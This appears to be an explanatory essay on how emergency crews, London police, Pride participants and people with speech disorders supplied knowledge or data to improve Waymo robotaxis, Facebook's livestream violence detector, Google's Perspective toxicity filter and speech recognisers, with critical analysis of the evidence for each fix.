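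Four months later, on 4 July, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show. Morrison's letter, sent on 8 July, described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews over the past several months. However, Waymo's fleet had also been growing, and a larger fleet can cause more incidents even if each car drives better than before. Determining whether fleet growth explains the pattern would require knowing how many emergency scenes the cars had passed without any problem.

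### Hand signals in Austin and on a test course

Austin has kept a public log of problems with driverless cars since 2023. It held 230 entries in early March 2026 and 248 by the end of April, including collisions, near misses, stalled cars and cars that ignored police officers. The entries are unverified, according to The Austin Chronicle, and cover more than one company.

In the best-known case, a gunman opened fire on West Sixth Street at about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026. A Waymo car that was picking up a passenger nearby tried a U-turn, stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance. The ambulance took another route, and officials concluded that the delay had not affected patients. This was the car that the officer drove away.

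A few minutes later, four or five Waymo cars stopped at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances queued behind them. This second blockage attracted less attention but is more informative. Firefighters and police officers waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after somebody contacted Waymo's remote staff. At a council meeting in April, police lieutenant William White said that officers had noticed this kind of trouble since July 2023 and that driverless cars were "complying more with traffic signals" than with officers.

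Yet in December 2024 the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD had confirmed from closed-course tests that Waymo's cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle an active accident scene. The tests were part of its assessment of Waymo's whole programme for emergency crews against an industry guide.

TÜV SÜD and White can both be right, because a closed-course test shows that a car can follow a hand signal, while White was describing how reliably cars do so on the street. Suppose that a robotaxi follows 98 out of every 100 hand signals. It would get through a test of ten signals without a mistake about 82% of the time. A fleet of such cars that met 1,000 signalling officers a month would still ignore about 20 of them, and those 20 would end up in a city's log. (These figures are invented. Waymo's announcement gives neither the number of tests nor the pass rate.)

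Occasional random misses do not explain what happened at Sixth and Guadalupe, though. A car that missed one signal in 50 at random would almost certainly have followed the next one, and the officers there kept trying for minutes. Something about the scene must have made the software fail every time. It was dark, emergency lights were probably flashing, and several people may have been gesturing at once. White's remark suggests that the software may instead have recognised the officers but given priority to the traffic light. A test course with one officer in daylight and no working traffic light would reveal none of these problems, so the failure would be a case of distribution shift between the test and the street.

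The software had also changed since the test. A release in August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault, and an update could similarly have weakened an ability that TÜV SÜD confirmed in 2024. Rivers reported that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 partly over police hand signals, so the problem was not just a misunderstanding by a few officers.

Audits of a company's procedures have a similar limit. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had also audited how it manages remote assistance. Waymo's chief safety officer presented the audit as a way to verify that the company's methods were "robust". The 53-minute wait came the next month. Procedures that an auditor correctly finds sensible for an ordinary day may still fail when hundreds of cars need help at once.

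### Training the firefighters instead

Much of the training in these cities has been for emergency workers rather than for the cars. Waymo had trained 2,500 emergency workers by the summer of 2023 and more than 15,000 by the end of 2024. In December 2025 it launched a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state highway safety offices. The course covers how to approach a Waymo car, get passengers out and disconnect the battery, according to GHSA (2025).

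This training is useful, and the officer in Austin who cleared the road was following Waymo's guide. But San Francisco's officials complained in 2023 that the training content did not address current problems and that separate lessons for every robotaxi company were a burden. In March 2026, Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, objected that Waymo still seemed to expect emergency crews to provide roadside assistance and was offering only "to help us train them better to do that", Futurism reported. The training also does not fix the fault, so an officer who has learned to move a stalled car still has to leave the emergency to do it.

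Waymo sent nobody to Austin's April meeting. It told The Austin Chronicle that it had already answered officials' questions about the shooting and given them a "detailed and confidential overview", including lessons learned and planned improvements. Austin's officials may know much more than the public about what went wrong. Because the overview is confidential, most of the firefighters and officers who had signalled to the cars cannot compare the company's explanation with what they saw.

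The company's strongest defence is its safety record. It calculates that its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. The Texas Tribune found fewer than two dozen collisions involving driverless cars in Austin in 2024. Travis County had 15,872 vehicle crashes of all kinds, but a fair comparison would have to account for the much smaller number of driverless cars.

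The firefighters' complaints are compatible with even a large reduction in crashes, because crash figures do not include ambulances that had to wait or turn back. A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain will probably have fewer serious crashes, but it will also block more streets. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) quotes Sam Gebler, the president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, describing lines of Waymo cars in which the first one doesn't know what to do and "the rest turn into paperweights". Better software could reduce both crashes and blockages, but as long as it is sometimes uncertain, Waymo has to choose how readily the cars stop.

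### Ordering the cars away

At a fire, a department needs the cars out of the way within minutes, and no company can retrain a model that fast. A company can instead set an exclusion zone, or geofence, which is an area on the map that it tells its cars to leave or avoid. Austin's officials expect companies to set a zone of about 1,000 feet (300 metres) around a major emergency. On the night of the shooting, Waymo set its zone late and made it "significantly smaller" than that, according to Roger Patterson, a commander in the county's ambulance service. Austin could do little about it because Texas bans cities from making their own rules for driverless cars.

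California has made this expectation a legal duty through its electronic orders, under a state law passed in 2024 and Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules from April 2026. Dispatchers can also send these orders, and can identify the area by address, junction or coordinates. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

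Under the statute's text on FindLaw, a company has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet", not to empty the area. The DMV first drafted a stricter rule that would have banned driverless cars from the zone until the agency that ordered it allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went further than the statute, and the final definition in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* refers only to the duty to issue direction. According to the California DMV press release, however, cars inside a zone must exit and no others may enter. Companies therefore have no equally clear deadline for getting the last car out.

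San Francisco officials told the commission in 2023 that a fire can double in size in one minute, so it could be four times as large after a two-minute wait for the company to instruct its cars. A department that has never used the system must first notify the company that it wants to begin, and the company then has up to 30 business days to provide the necessary information.

The law also requires a company to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, have it moved as the official directs, or let the official move it. Mahmood compared this limit with the wait of almost an hour during the power cut and called the gap "massive". To meet the limit during another power cut, Waymo would need either many more people on duty or cars that send far fewer requests for help, so the rule may indirectly push the company to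 improve its software.

The rules also give California more information. The DMV now requires companies to report system failures and cases in which a car becomes immobilised, which should provide some of the figures that San Francisco lacked in 2023. Another law, SB 1246, became final on 30 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's summary (2026), it requires operators to keep data on staffing, response times and emergency responses and to give it to state regulators. But some of California's requirements may not survive a challenge. Inside Global Tech notes that the rule requiring a two-way voice device in each car might encroach on federal authority over vehicle design.

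Exclusion zones might have helped in Austin. According to Patterson, the Waymo car blocked the ambulance about eight minutes after the first emergency call. If a dispatcher had sent a message two minutes after the call and Waymo had met California's limit, the four or five cars at Sixth and Guadalupe would have had several minutes' notice to stay away. A zone would probably have helped less with the car that blocked the ambulance, since it was already near the shooting. An order to leave would have required it to turn around in a crowded street, which is how it got stuck.

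In 2023, San Francisco pointed the companies to its public emergency alerts. At the March 2026 hearing, the city's fire and emergency departments recommended connecting their "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative said he could not commit to that at the hearing. Since July, emergency officials who have set up the system have been able to send a binding order instead.

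Such an order could also become training signal. It gives the time and place of an emergency in machine-readable form, so a company could use it to find the recordings from every nearby car and check how early each car recognised the scene. Over a year, a busy fire department would label hundreds of emergencies this way without writing extra reports. The law lets companies choose whether to use the orders for this purpose.

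## London police footage and Facebook's violence detector

Facebook went looking for help, whereas the schools and fire departments had to persuade a company to take an interest in what they knew. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook's software did not recognise what the video showed. Six months later the company announced that London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) would film its firearms training so that the software could learn what a shooting looks like from the shooter's point of view.

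### Why the classifier missed the livestream

Facebook used a model called a classifier to score each live video from 0 to 1 for graphic violence. A separate system then decides whether to delete a post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer, according to *How enforcement technology works* by Facebook's parent company, Meta. The Christchurch video scored 0.11, below the 0.65 threshold for action, according to a leaked internal review.

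Facebook could have considered lowering the threshold if the video had scored 0.6, but its score of 0.11 was too low for that. People start millions of livestreams a day, and a threshold low enough to catch this one would probably also have flagged many birthday parties and football matches. Facebook therefore had to train the classifier to score such videos higher.

Facebook blamed its failure to detect the Christchurch video on a lack of examples. Rosen (2019) explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that a classifier needs "many thousands of examples" of the content it is supposed to find. Facebook had enough for nudity, terrorist propaganda and most graphic violence, but attacks like this one are rare. The gunman had also worn a camera on his helmet, and Facebook's Neil Potts told British lawmakers that footage from that viewpoint "was a type of video we had not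 seen before" (Fortune, *Facebook Executive Testifies on AI Failure to Detect the Christchurch Mosque Shooting*, 2019).

This is a distribution shift. Bystanders presumably film most videos of violence, so the attacker is in the picture. A helmet camera shows little of him except his hands and the gun. Facebook already carried plenty of video with that view, but it came from people livestreaming shooting games. Rosen worried that if the system flagged thousands of games, reviewers could miss the real attack among them. Suppose people start two million livestreams a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000. Reviewers would get 2,000 false alarms a day, and perhaps one real attack a year. (These figures are invented.)

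Facebook's other safeguards failed too. Fewer than 200 people watched the video live, and none of them reported it. The first report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook's fast queue for recently ended livestreams covered only reports of suicide, so this report went through slower procedures.

Facebook could fix some of this without training data. According to Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*, Facebook let viewers report violence or terrorism with one click. It also began suspending people from Live, for example for 30 days, the first time they broke its most serious rules. Under the old rules, an account that Facebook had flagged internally as a potential terrorist's could still broadcast.

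### Filming in London

Facebook's *Combating Hate and Extremism* (2019) announced that the company was seeking footage from police firearms training in the UK and the US. The company wanted to get better at detecting real first-person violence and to stop mistaking films and games for it.

Baynes (2019) reported in *Facebook to use Met Police firearms videos to detect live-streamed terror attacks* that Facebook would supply body cameras for firearms officers of London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) to wear during their regular training. Filming had begun by 24 October, according to Thompson (2019) in *MPS firearms officers begin filming training for counter-terror initiative*. The officers rehearse for terrorist attacks and hostage-takings on land, water and public transport, and their cameras would record a "shooter" perspective, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Firearms Officers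 Film Training For Counter Terrorism Initiative*. The Met would also give the footage to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to share with other technology companies. Erin Saltman, a counter-terrorism policy manager at Facebook, promised that the company would make the resulting technology available to the rest of the industry.

The plan was sensible because Facebook had said what footage it lacked, and the police could produce it repeatedly without hurting anyone. Few people other than firearms officers could lawfully stage such scenes, though the officers were not the people this failure had harmed. The labels would be as reliable as those from Austin's parking lot, and the settings would be more varied.

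But staged footage has weaknesses. Firearms officers train in teams, move like professionals and do not shoot real victims. If most of the violent examples came from these exercises, a model could score well on them by learning to recognise police training, then fail to detect a lone attacker. The cameras could also mislead the model if they gave the police footage a distinctive look that the harmless videos lacked.

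The Met could have set aside a few exercises as a held-out test. A low score would have been a clear warning, although a high score would not have proved that the system could recognise a real attack. No public evidence suggests that anyone ran such a test.

### Twelve seconds and 0.96

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, including the company's 22-page review of its response to the Christchurch attack. Gizmodo reported that Facebook had gathered footage from police and body cameras, "recreational shootings and simulations", and military videos to retrain its software. It also used video games as counterexamples, labelled as harmless so that the model would learn to distinguish them from real violence.

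According to the review, Facebook's systems now needed about 12 seconds of a broadcast to detect violence, down from five minutes. The Christchurch video's score rose from 0.11 to 0.96.

A cut that large would matter a great deal, because stopping a broadcast after a few seconds would leave little to copy. People viewed the original video only about 4,000 times before Facebook removed it, but at least one viewer saved a copy, and Facebook then removed 1.5 million copies in 24 hours. A video flagged after 12 seconds might not be removed immediately, however, since a reviewer may still have to look at it.

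The London footage cannot have contributed to either figure, because the review is dated 27 June 2019, almost three months before Facebook announced its partnership with the London police. At most, the review is evidence that similar footage helps. The Met said its recordings would join video that Facebook was already using from American police, according to Arab News' *Facebook taps London police to track terror livestreams*. The effect of the American police footage is hard to isolate, because the training set also contained military and recreational footage, and Facebook has not published a comparison of the classifier with and without each part.

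The score of 0.96 is weak evidence for another reason. The engineers had set out to fix the classifier's failure on the Christchurch video, and they were unlikely to consider the work finished while the video still scored 0.11. If the training set included the video or any of its copies, the new score shows mainly that the model had memorised it. Even if they kept every copy out, they knew which video the new version had to detect and could adjust the system until it did. One high score also doesn't show how many harmless videos score above 0.65. The engineers would have needed first-person footage of other attacks to learn whether the classifier had improved at recognising attacks in general, but they were short of such footage.

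The 12-second figure may cover all violations on Facebook Live, not just shootings. In September 2019 Facebook's head of global policy management told a US Senate committee that the company's AI took an average of 12 seconds to find a violation of any kind on Facebook Live, "a 90% reduction" from a few months earlier (Bickert (2019), in *Testimony of Monika Bickert*). A fall from five minutes to 12 seconds would be a 96% reduction, and a 90% reduction would have started from two minutes, so Facebook was probably using two baselines.

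An average like this also leaves out every violation the AI never finds. If the AI finds ten of 100 violent broadcasts after 12 seconds each and misses the other 90, the average detection time is still 12 seconds.

Some of the gain in speed may not have come from training. If the old system waited five minutes before examining a livestream, Facebook could have saved most of that time by starting the same classifier sooner. The rise from 0.11 to 0.96 is therefore better evidence that the model itself changed, although it concerns only one video.

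At the Senate hearing, almost three months after the review, Bickert said Facebook was trying to gather police videos to train the system to recognise violence better, according to Courthouse News. This suggests that the company did not take a score of 0.96 on one video as proof that it had enough data.

### Paintball and a car wash

In October 2021 The Wall Street Journal used documents from Haugen to report that Facebook's AI still could not consistently identify first-person shooting videos, according to The Next Web's *Facebook wants you to believe its AI is working against hate speech* (2021). Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) reports that the software had labelled mass shooters' livestreams as paintball games or a trip through a car wash.

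The paintball error is easier to explain than the car wash error, because a paintball player's helmet camera also records a pair of hands, a gun and people running away. Counterexamples can make such errors more likely, since a model trained to ignore thousands of harmless shooting videos may also ignore a real attack that resembles them. Ars Technica also reported that, according to company insiders, Facebook's leaders worried more about removing too much than too little, and engineers had therefore become more likely to train models to avoid false alarms. Those insiders were talking about moderation in general, but the same preference would make a shooting detector miss more attacks.

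The Journal's evidence does not contradict the 0.96 figure, because a classifier that recognises one video well but shootings in general poorly would produce both results. But Ars Technica gives no dates for the mislabelled livestreams, so some may predate the retraining. Gizmodo mentions two shootings that the system failed to flag on Facebook Live in 2020. Both came after the retraining and the London filming, but it is unclear whether either video had the first-person view that the police footage was meant to teach the system to recognise.

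According to the same documents, Facebook's AI removed posts that accounted for only 0.6% of the views of violence and incitement on the platform. The company estimated such figures by running its tools on a sample of posts and having human moderators check the results. That is a reasonable way to measure common violations, but a sample of ordinary posts would almost never contain a livestreamed attack, so we can learn very little about the shooting detector from the 0.6% figure.

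Facebook replied within hours, according to ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, objected that critics were looking only at removals, when the company also shows doubtful posts to fewer people and flags others for review. He argued that the best measure was prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. For hate speech, it had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters, to 0.05%. He also defended the high threshold for automatic removal, arguing that a lower one would delete more posts by people describing or condemning hate speech.

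This is a fair defence of Facebook's record on hate speech, but Rosen did not mention first-person shootings, and prevalence would be a poor way to measure them. Facebook had more than two billion monthly users in 2019. Even if each had looked at only one post in March, the 4,000 views of the original Christchurch video would have been 0.0002% of the total. Facebook could miss every livestreamed attack and its prevalence figures would barely change. The harm from such a video depends on what happens after those first few thousand views.

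### Live detection since the London filming

Neither Facebook nor the Met seems to have published what happened to the London footage. The BBC's *Facebook's counter-terrorist training* confirms that the police were sharing it with the company. It is not known how many hours they filmed, whether Facebook trained a model on the recordings, or which companies received them from the Home Office. Facebook had asked for the footage and paid for at least the cameras, so it probably used the recordings, but that is an inference from its motives.

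The fullest recent description of live detection comes from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which can legally require companies to answer its questions. *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025) contains Meta's answers for April 2023 to February 2024. During that period, Facebook Live and Instagram Live used classifiers for video, audio and text, along with keywords, signals from users' behaviour and a tool that matches known videos. Meta also prioritised reports about live video and had staff on call day and night for violent events. The video classifiers might derive from the one Facebook retrained in 2019, but Meta gave eSafety only names such as "Proprietary Meta Classifier 1".

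These answers show that Meta had detectors running, but not how well they worked. For several other parts of its services, Meta reported the share of terrorist and violent extremist material removed in Australia that it had found before anyone reported it. The share was 96.2% for Facebook's Newsfeed, but Meta gave no separate figure for Live. Such a figure would not have settled much, since Rosen himself had pointed out in 2021 that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

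Meta used no detection on Messenger Rooms, its group video calls for up to 50 people. It told eSafety that these calls were private and that monitoring them could conflict with laws such as the US Wiretap Act. The regulator found this concerning, given Meta's public commitments after Christchurch. Similarly, eSafety's November 2025 report found that Meta looked for livestreamed child sexual abuse on Facebook Live but not on Messenger. Meta's answers about terrorism are nearly three years old, and it may have replaced the classifiers since.

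The plan to share the London footage with other companies through the Home Office assumed that they also lacked examples, which may have been true of some. The footage couldn't improve detection at Telegram, a messaging service that lets people broadcast to large channels, because Telegram had no tools for detecting terrorist livestreams. It told eSafety this was because livestreaming made up a "generally insignificant share" of its use.

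## LGBTIQ statements and Google's toxicity filter

Facebook had too few examples of the violence it wanted to detect, whereas Google had too few harmless comments containing the word "gay" in the training data for Perspective, a tool that scores online comments for abuse. Most comments containing the word were abusive, so Perspective gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In 2018 Google asked LGBTIQ people (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, intersex and queer) to write about themselves, so that models could learn how they use these words.

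### How "gay" became a sign of abuse

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017. The tool scores short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. Each website decides what to do with the score. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day and its users included The New York Times.

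Jigsaw's own engineers explained the fault. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a model trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the engineers' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Rounding that to 10% gives these counts for every 100,000 comments:

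| | Toxic | Not toxic | Share that is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| Comments containing "gay" | 300 | 200 | 60% |

A comment with "gay" in it was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. In a long comment, the model can also use the other words, but in "I am a gay man" the only informative word is "gay", which wrongly suggests that the comment is toxic. The model could have learned which uses of "gay" are harmless, but it had only 200 examples in 100,000 to learn from.

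The model needed more harmless comments containing the word. Relabelling the existing comments would not have helped, because the labels were mostly correct, as *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) points out. To bring the toxic share down to 10%, Jigsaw would have had to add 2,500 harmless comments to the 200 in the table.

The harm a wrong score does depends on how the website uses it. If a site automatically removes every comment that scores above a threshold, people will struggle to discuss being gay there. Dixon and colleagues note that if moderators instead check the highest-scoring comments first, harmless comments containing "gay" might even appear sooner than others.

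### Statements from Pride

Google's Creative Lab in Sydney launched Project Respect at the city's Gay and Lesbian Mardi Gras in February 2018. *Promoting pride and respect with artificial intelligence* (Sillitoe, 2018) invited people to write a statement about themselves or someone they loved. Google promised to put the statements into an open dataset that developers anywhere could use to train their models. The team also took the project to Pride events in Auckland and San Francisco and collected statements on a website.

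Contributors entered up to three words to describe themselves, then wrote a positive statement using them. Google's *Fairness matters* gives the example "I'm gay and I'm proud to be out". According to the portfolio of Ramkumar Shankar, who worked on the website, Perspective picked out the word it rated most toxic, and each submission was meant to lower that word's score.

These statements were well suited to correcting the fault because they were short and harmless and contained the words that Perspective scored wrongly. Dixon and colleagues had warned that harmless comments of this kind were so rare in ordinary discussions that collecting them might be prohibitively expensive. Contributors also chose their own words, whereas the engineers had written their list of 51 identity terms by hand and could easily have missed some.

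But nobody outside Google seems to know how many statements it collected, and none of its announcements gives a number. In April 2019 the company still planned to release the dataset later that year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google reclaiming identity labels to improve machine learning abuse filters* (2019). That August, Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell (2019) wrote in *Interpreting Social Respect* that the data "will be open sourced". No record of a release has turned up since. *PROJECT: RESPECT*, an account from inside the Creative Lab, recalls that Google's charitable arm, Google.org, took over the project in 2019 and expanded it worldwide, but then something went wrong and "nothing else happened".

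There is also no record that Google trained Perspective on the statements. Their only documented use was in a test by Hutchinson and colleagues, who compared versions 1 and 6 of Perspective's toxicity model. Google had already altered version 6 to reduce the bias. A neural network converts a comment into long lists of numbers before it produces a score. The researchers used the Project Respect statements to find a direction in those numbers that represented positive language about LGBTIQ people. They then shifted other comments slightly in that direction and checked whether the toxicity score rose or fell. The shift raised the score fairly often in version 1 and much less often in version 6.

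This is good evidence that Perspective had improved, but the researchers used the statements only to measure the improvement. Hutchinson told a conference in Sydney that the idea was to build a "targeted test data set". Testing can also count as uptake, but the researchers tested two versions that Google had already trained, and they did not connect their results to any later release. Contributors may have expected more, since the Irish Times' *Weblog* told readers that Google aimed to train its system on the statements.

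### 4,620 passages from Wikipedia

To correct their model without volunteers, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the misjudged words and added them to the training data as non-toxic examples. They checked 1,000 and found 99.5% were non-toxic. They also matched the passages to the comments in length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. By the same arithmetic as in the table, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200 of the 4,620 passages.

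The engineers then trained three kinds of model, ten times each: one on the original comments alone, one on the comments plus the chosen passages, and one on the comments plus 4,620 random pieces of Wikipedia text. They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting different identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". For each term, they calculated how often a model wrongly flagged harmless sentences, and then added up how far these rates were from the overall rate. A lower total means the model's error rates vary less between terms.

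The total fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, with the chosen passages. It rose slightly, to 77.72, with the random text, so the improvement came from the content of the passages and not just from having more data. The model's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones hardly changed (0.959 instead of 0.960, where 1 is perfect). A 29% drop is large for an addition of less than 4% to the training data, although most of the unevenness remained. Artificial sentences are also much simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later proposed measures that work on real comments.

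*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) describes a method that gives some training examples more weight than others, so it needs no new text. In the table above, counting each harmless comment with "gay" 13.5 times as heavily as each toxic one would have the same effect on the balance as adding 2,500 harmless comments. On three datasets, the method reduced bias about as well as adding or altering data did.

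Google therefore did not need Project Respect to make Perspective fairer to plain self-descriptions. The statements might still have worked better, since people in comment sections write "I'm a lesbian" more often than they write like an encyclopedia, and reweighting only reuses comments a company already has. But if the statements were all proud, a model could learn to treat "proud" and "happy" as signs of a harmless comment, and might still wrongly rate "my gay neighbour parked across my drive again" as toxic. Google could have tested this by repeating the engineers' experiment with the statements in place of the Wikipedia passages, but it has not published such a comparison.

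### Later audits

By 2020, Perspective had improved most visibly on the examples that had drawn public criticism. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* compared the tool's scores at the time with its scores from August 2017. Some sentences that had scored badly in 2017 did better, but the tool still made similar mistakes on other common phrases.

For a far larger 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation tools, from Jigsaw, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud business, between March and August 2024. In one experiment, they changed only the group named in a sentence, from a majority to a minority. Switching to "gay" raised the toxicity score by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ category. The industry still had this problem seven years after Jigsaw's engineers described it and published a partial remedy.

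Perspective did better than most of its rivals here. In a sample of false alarms that the researchers checked by hand, neutral sentences that only named a group made up 6% of Perspective's false alarms, compared with 15% to 27% for the other tools. On a dataset of mostly implicit, partly machine-written hate speech, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts, the lowest rate of the five. But it also missed 75.4% of the hateful texts, the highest rate, and a tool that flags few texts of any kind will produce few false alarms. On short social media posts with more explicit language, it wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless ones, and "gay" was among the five words that contributed most to those errors.

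Slurs accounted for 23% of Perspective's false alarms in the sample, a larger share than for any other tool. So the tool had become relatively good at judging the kind of sentence that people wrote for Project Respect, but remained bad at recognizing harmless uses of slurs, which are also common among LGBTIQ people. If Jigsaw had added many harmless sentences with ordinary identity terms to the training data, this pattern would be likely, whether the sentences came from Wikipedia or from the statements from Pride.

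### Mock insults between friends

Drag queens often insult one another affectionately. Linguists call this mock impoliteness, and some have argued that it helps LGBTIQ people cope with hostility. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran the tweets of prominent American drag queens through Perspective, which rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

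The ranking is less absurd than it looks because Perspective measures rudeness, and even a perfect measure of rudeness would give a white nationalist's polite argument for racial segregation a low score. Dias Oliva and colleagues reached a stronger finding by reading the tweets, which showed that Perspective failed to recognise when conventionally offensive words carried a different meaning among LGBTIQ people.

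More statements from a Pride stall would probably not have fixed this. People describing themselves at a stall or on Google's website write something like "I'm a happy lesbian", which shares few words with the slurs and swear words a drag queen uses to tease a friend. A model that learns that "lesbian" isn't toxic has learned almost nothing about those insults.

Collecting insults would be of limited help, because their meaning depends on who is speaking. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, made templates from 109 tweets by non-binary people and inserted various slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting texts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur refers to, and 82.4% if the author did not.

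Suppose that 100 people post the same sentence, half of them members of the group, and that these rates apply. About eight of the 50 posts by members would be harmful, as would about 41 of the 50 by outsiders. Perspective receives only the text, so it must give all 100 posts the same score. Flagging them all would be wrong about 51 times, and flagging none about 49 times. More training examples could raise or lower the score, but they could not separate the harmful posts from the harmless ones. That would require information about the speaker, the target or the conversation.

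Some posts make clear that the speaker belongs to the group, for example by using "us". Dorn and colleagues had 464 such texts, and only 8% of those that Perspective flagged were harmful. That figure makes the tool look worse than it was, because the published rates imply that only about 15 of the 464 texts were harmful, so even a modest number of false alarms would outnumber the correct flags. Perspective seems to have wrongly flagged about 80 of the remaining 449, or 18%. The researchers had also chosen tweets that another toxicity classifier, Detoxify, rated as highly toxic, so the error rate on everyday posts is probably lower. Still, 18% is a lot of harmless posts for a website to hide.

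The same study also tested general-purpose language models with the missing information added. When Meta's LLaMA 2 was given only the text, 19% of the posts it flagged as harmful were actually harmful, assuming that members of the group had written them. Adding that the author was a member barely changed the figure (18%), while adding four worked examples with explanations raised it to 40%. Much stronger models have since replaced LLaMA 2, so the exact numbers are out of date, but in this experiment a few explained examples helped more than stating the author's identity alone.

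A more recent dataset comes closer to what a filter would need. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann et al., 2025) contains 3,405 sentences with queer slang from film subtitles, Reddit and podcasts, and 33 volunteers labelled a sample to check the researchers' own labels. Unlike Google, the team published the number of examples and released the data, under an open licence where the law allowed. Because of the risk of misuse, it shares another 121 sentences with researchers only on request. Members of the community apparently wrote these sentences, which might or might not be harmful. They are the sentences most like mock insults, so a filter needs them most, but the community also has the most reason to keep them private.

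### What survives the shutdown

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind and that the company will not help users move to another one.

The closure also means outsiders can no longer find out what changed Perspective's behaviour. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. They complain that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a log of changes or letting users stay on a fixed version. They cite an experiment in which researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number rated toxic by 49%.

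A change that large could easily mislead a community. Suppose a Pride organiser had saved the scores of 100 proud statements in 2018 and checked them again two years later. If the scores had fallen, the organiser might have concluded that Google had listened. But the scores of many unrelated texts may have fallen too, and nobody outside Jigsaw could tell a targeted repair from a general shift without knowing which version produced which score. Hutchinson and colleagues could make their comparison because they knew they had versions 1 and 6.

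When a company shuts down a product, whatever a community taught the product's model is lost unless the company releases the model or the data. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which will let researchers study its past errors but not test new sentences. They have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave the people who labelled comments. Meta set a precedent in 2022 when it handed Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it.

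Google and DeepMind, among others, used Perspective to remove toxic text from the data on which they trained language models. Because Perspective flagged harmless LGBTIQ speech too often, this filtering probably removed too much of it, leaving those models less chance to learn how LGBTIQ people talk. This effect may persist even after Perspective is corrected or switched off, because neither step restores the removed text.

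Comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions were later used to train Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Google's filter, which inherited some of the same biases. Google could have released the Project Respect statements for similar reuse, and it still could. It might worry about privacy, since people wrote about their health, careers and families, and it can't ask anonymous contributors for permission again. But Google had told them that the dataset they were writing for would be public.

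## Recordings from people whom speech recognition misunderstands

Since April 2023, people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and other conditions that affect speech have been recording their voices for the Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Google never released the statements it collected at Pride, but about 65 organisations are using the Illinois recordings, according to the project's *Conduct research through the project*. Several have measured how much training on the recordings improves a speech recogniser (a program that turns speech into text).

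### Why recognisers fail

Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles in the lips, tongue, throat and chest that produce speech. It can result from Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. People with dysarthria may blur consonants, distort vowels, sound nasal or vary in speed, according to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025). Speech recognisers learn how words sound mostly from typical speakers, many of them audiobook narrators, so dysarthric speech is another distribution shift.

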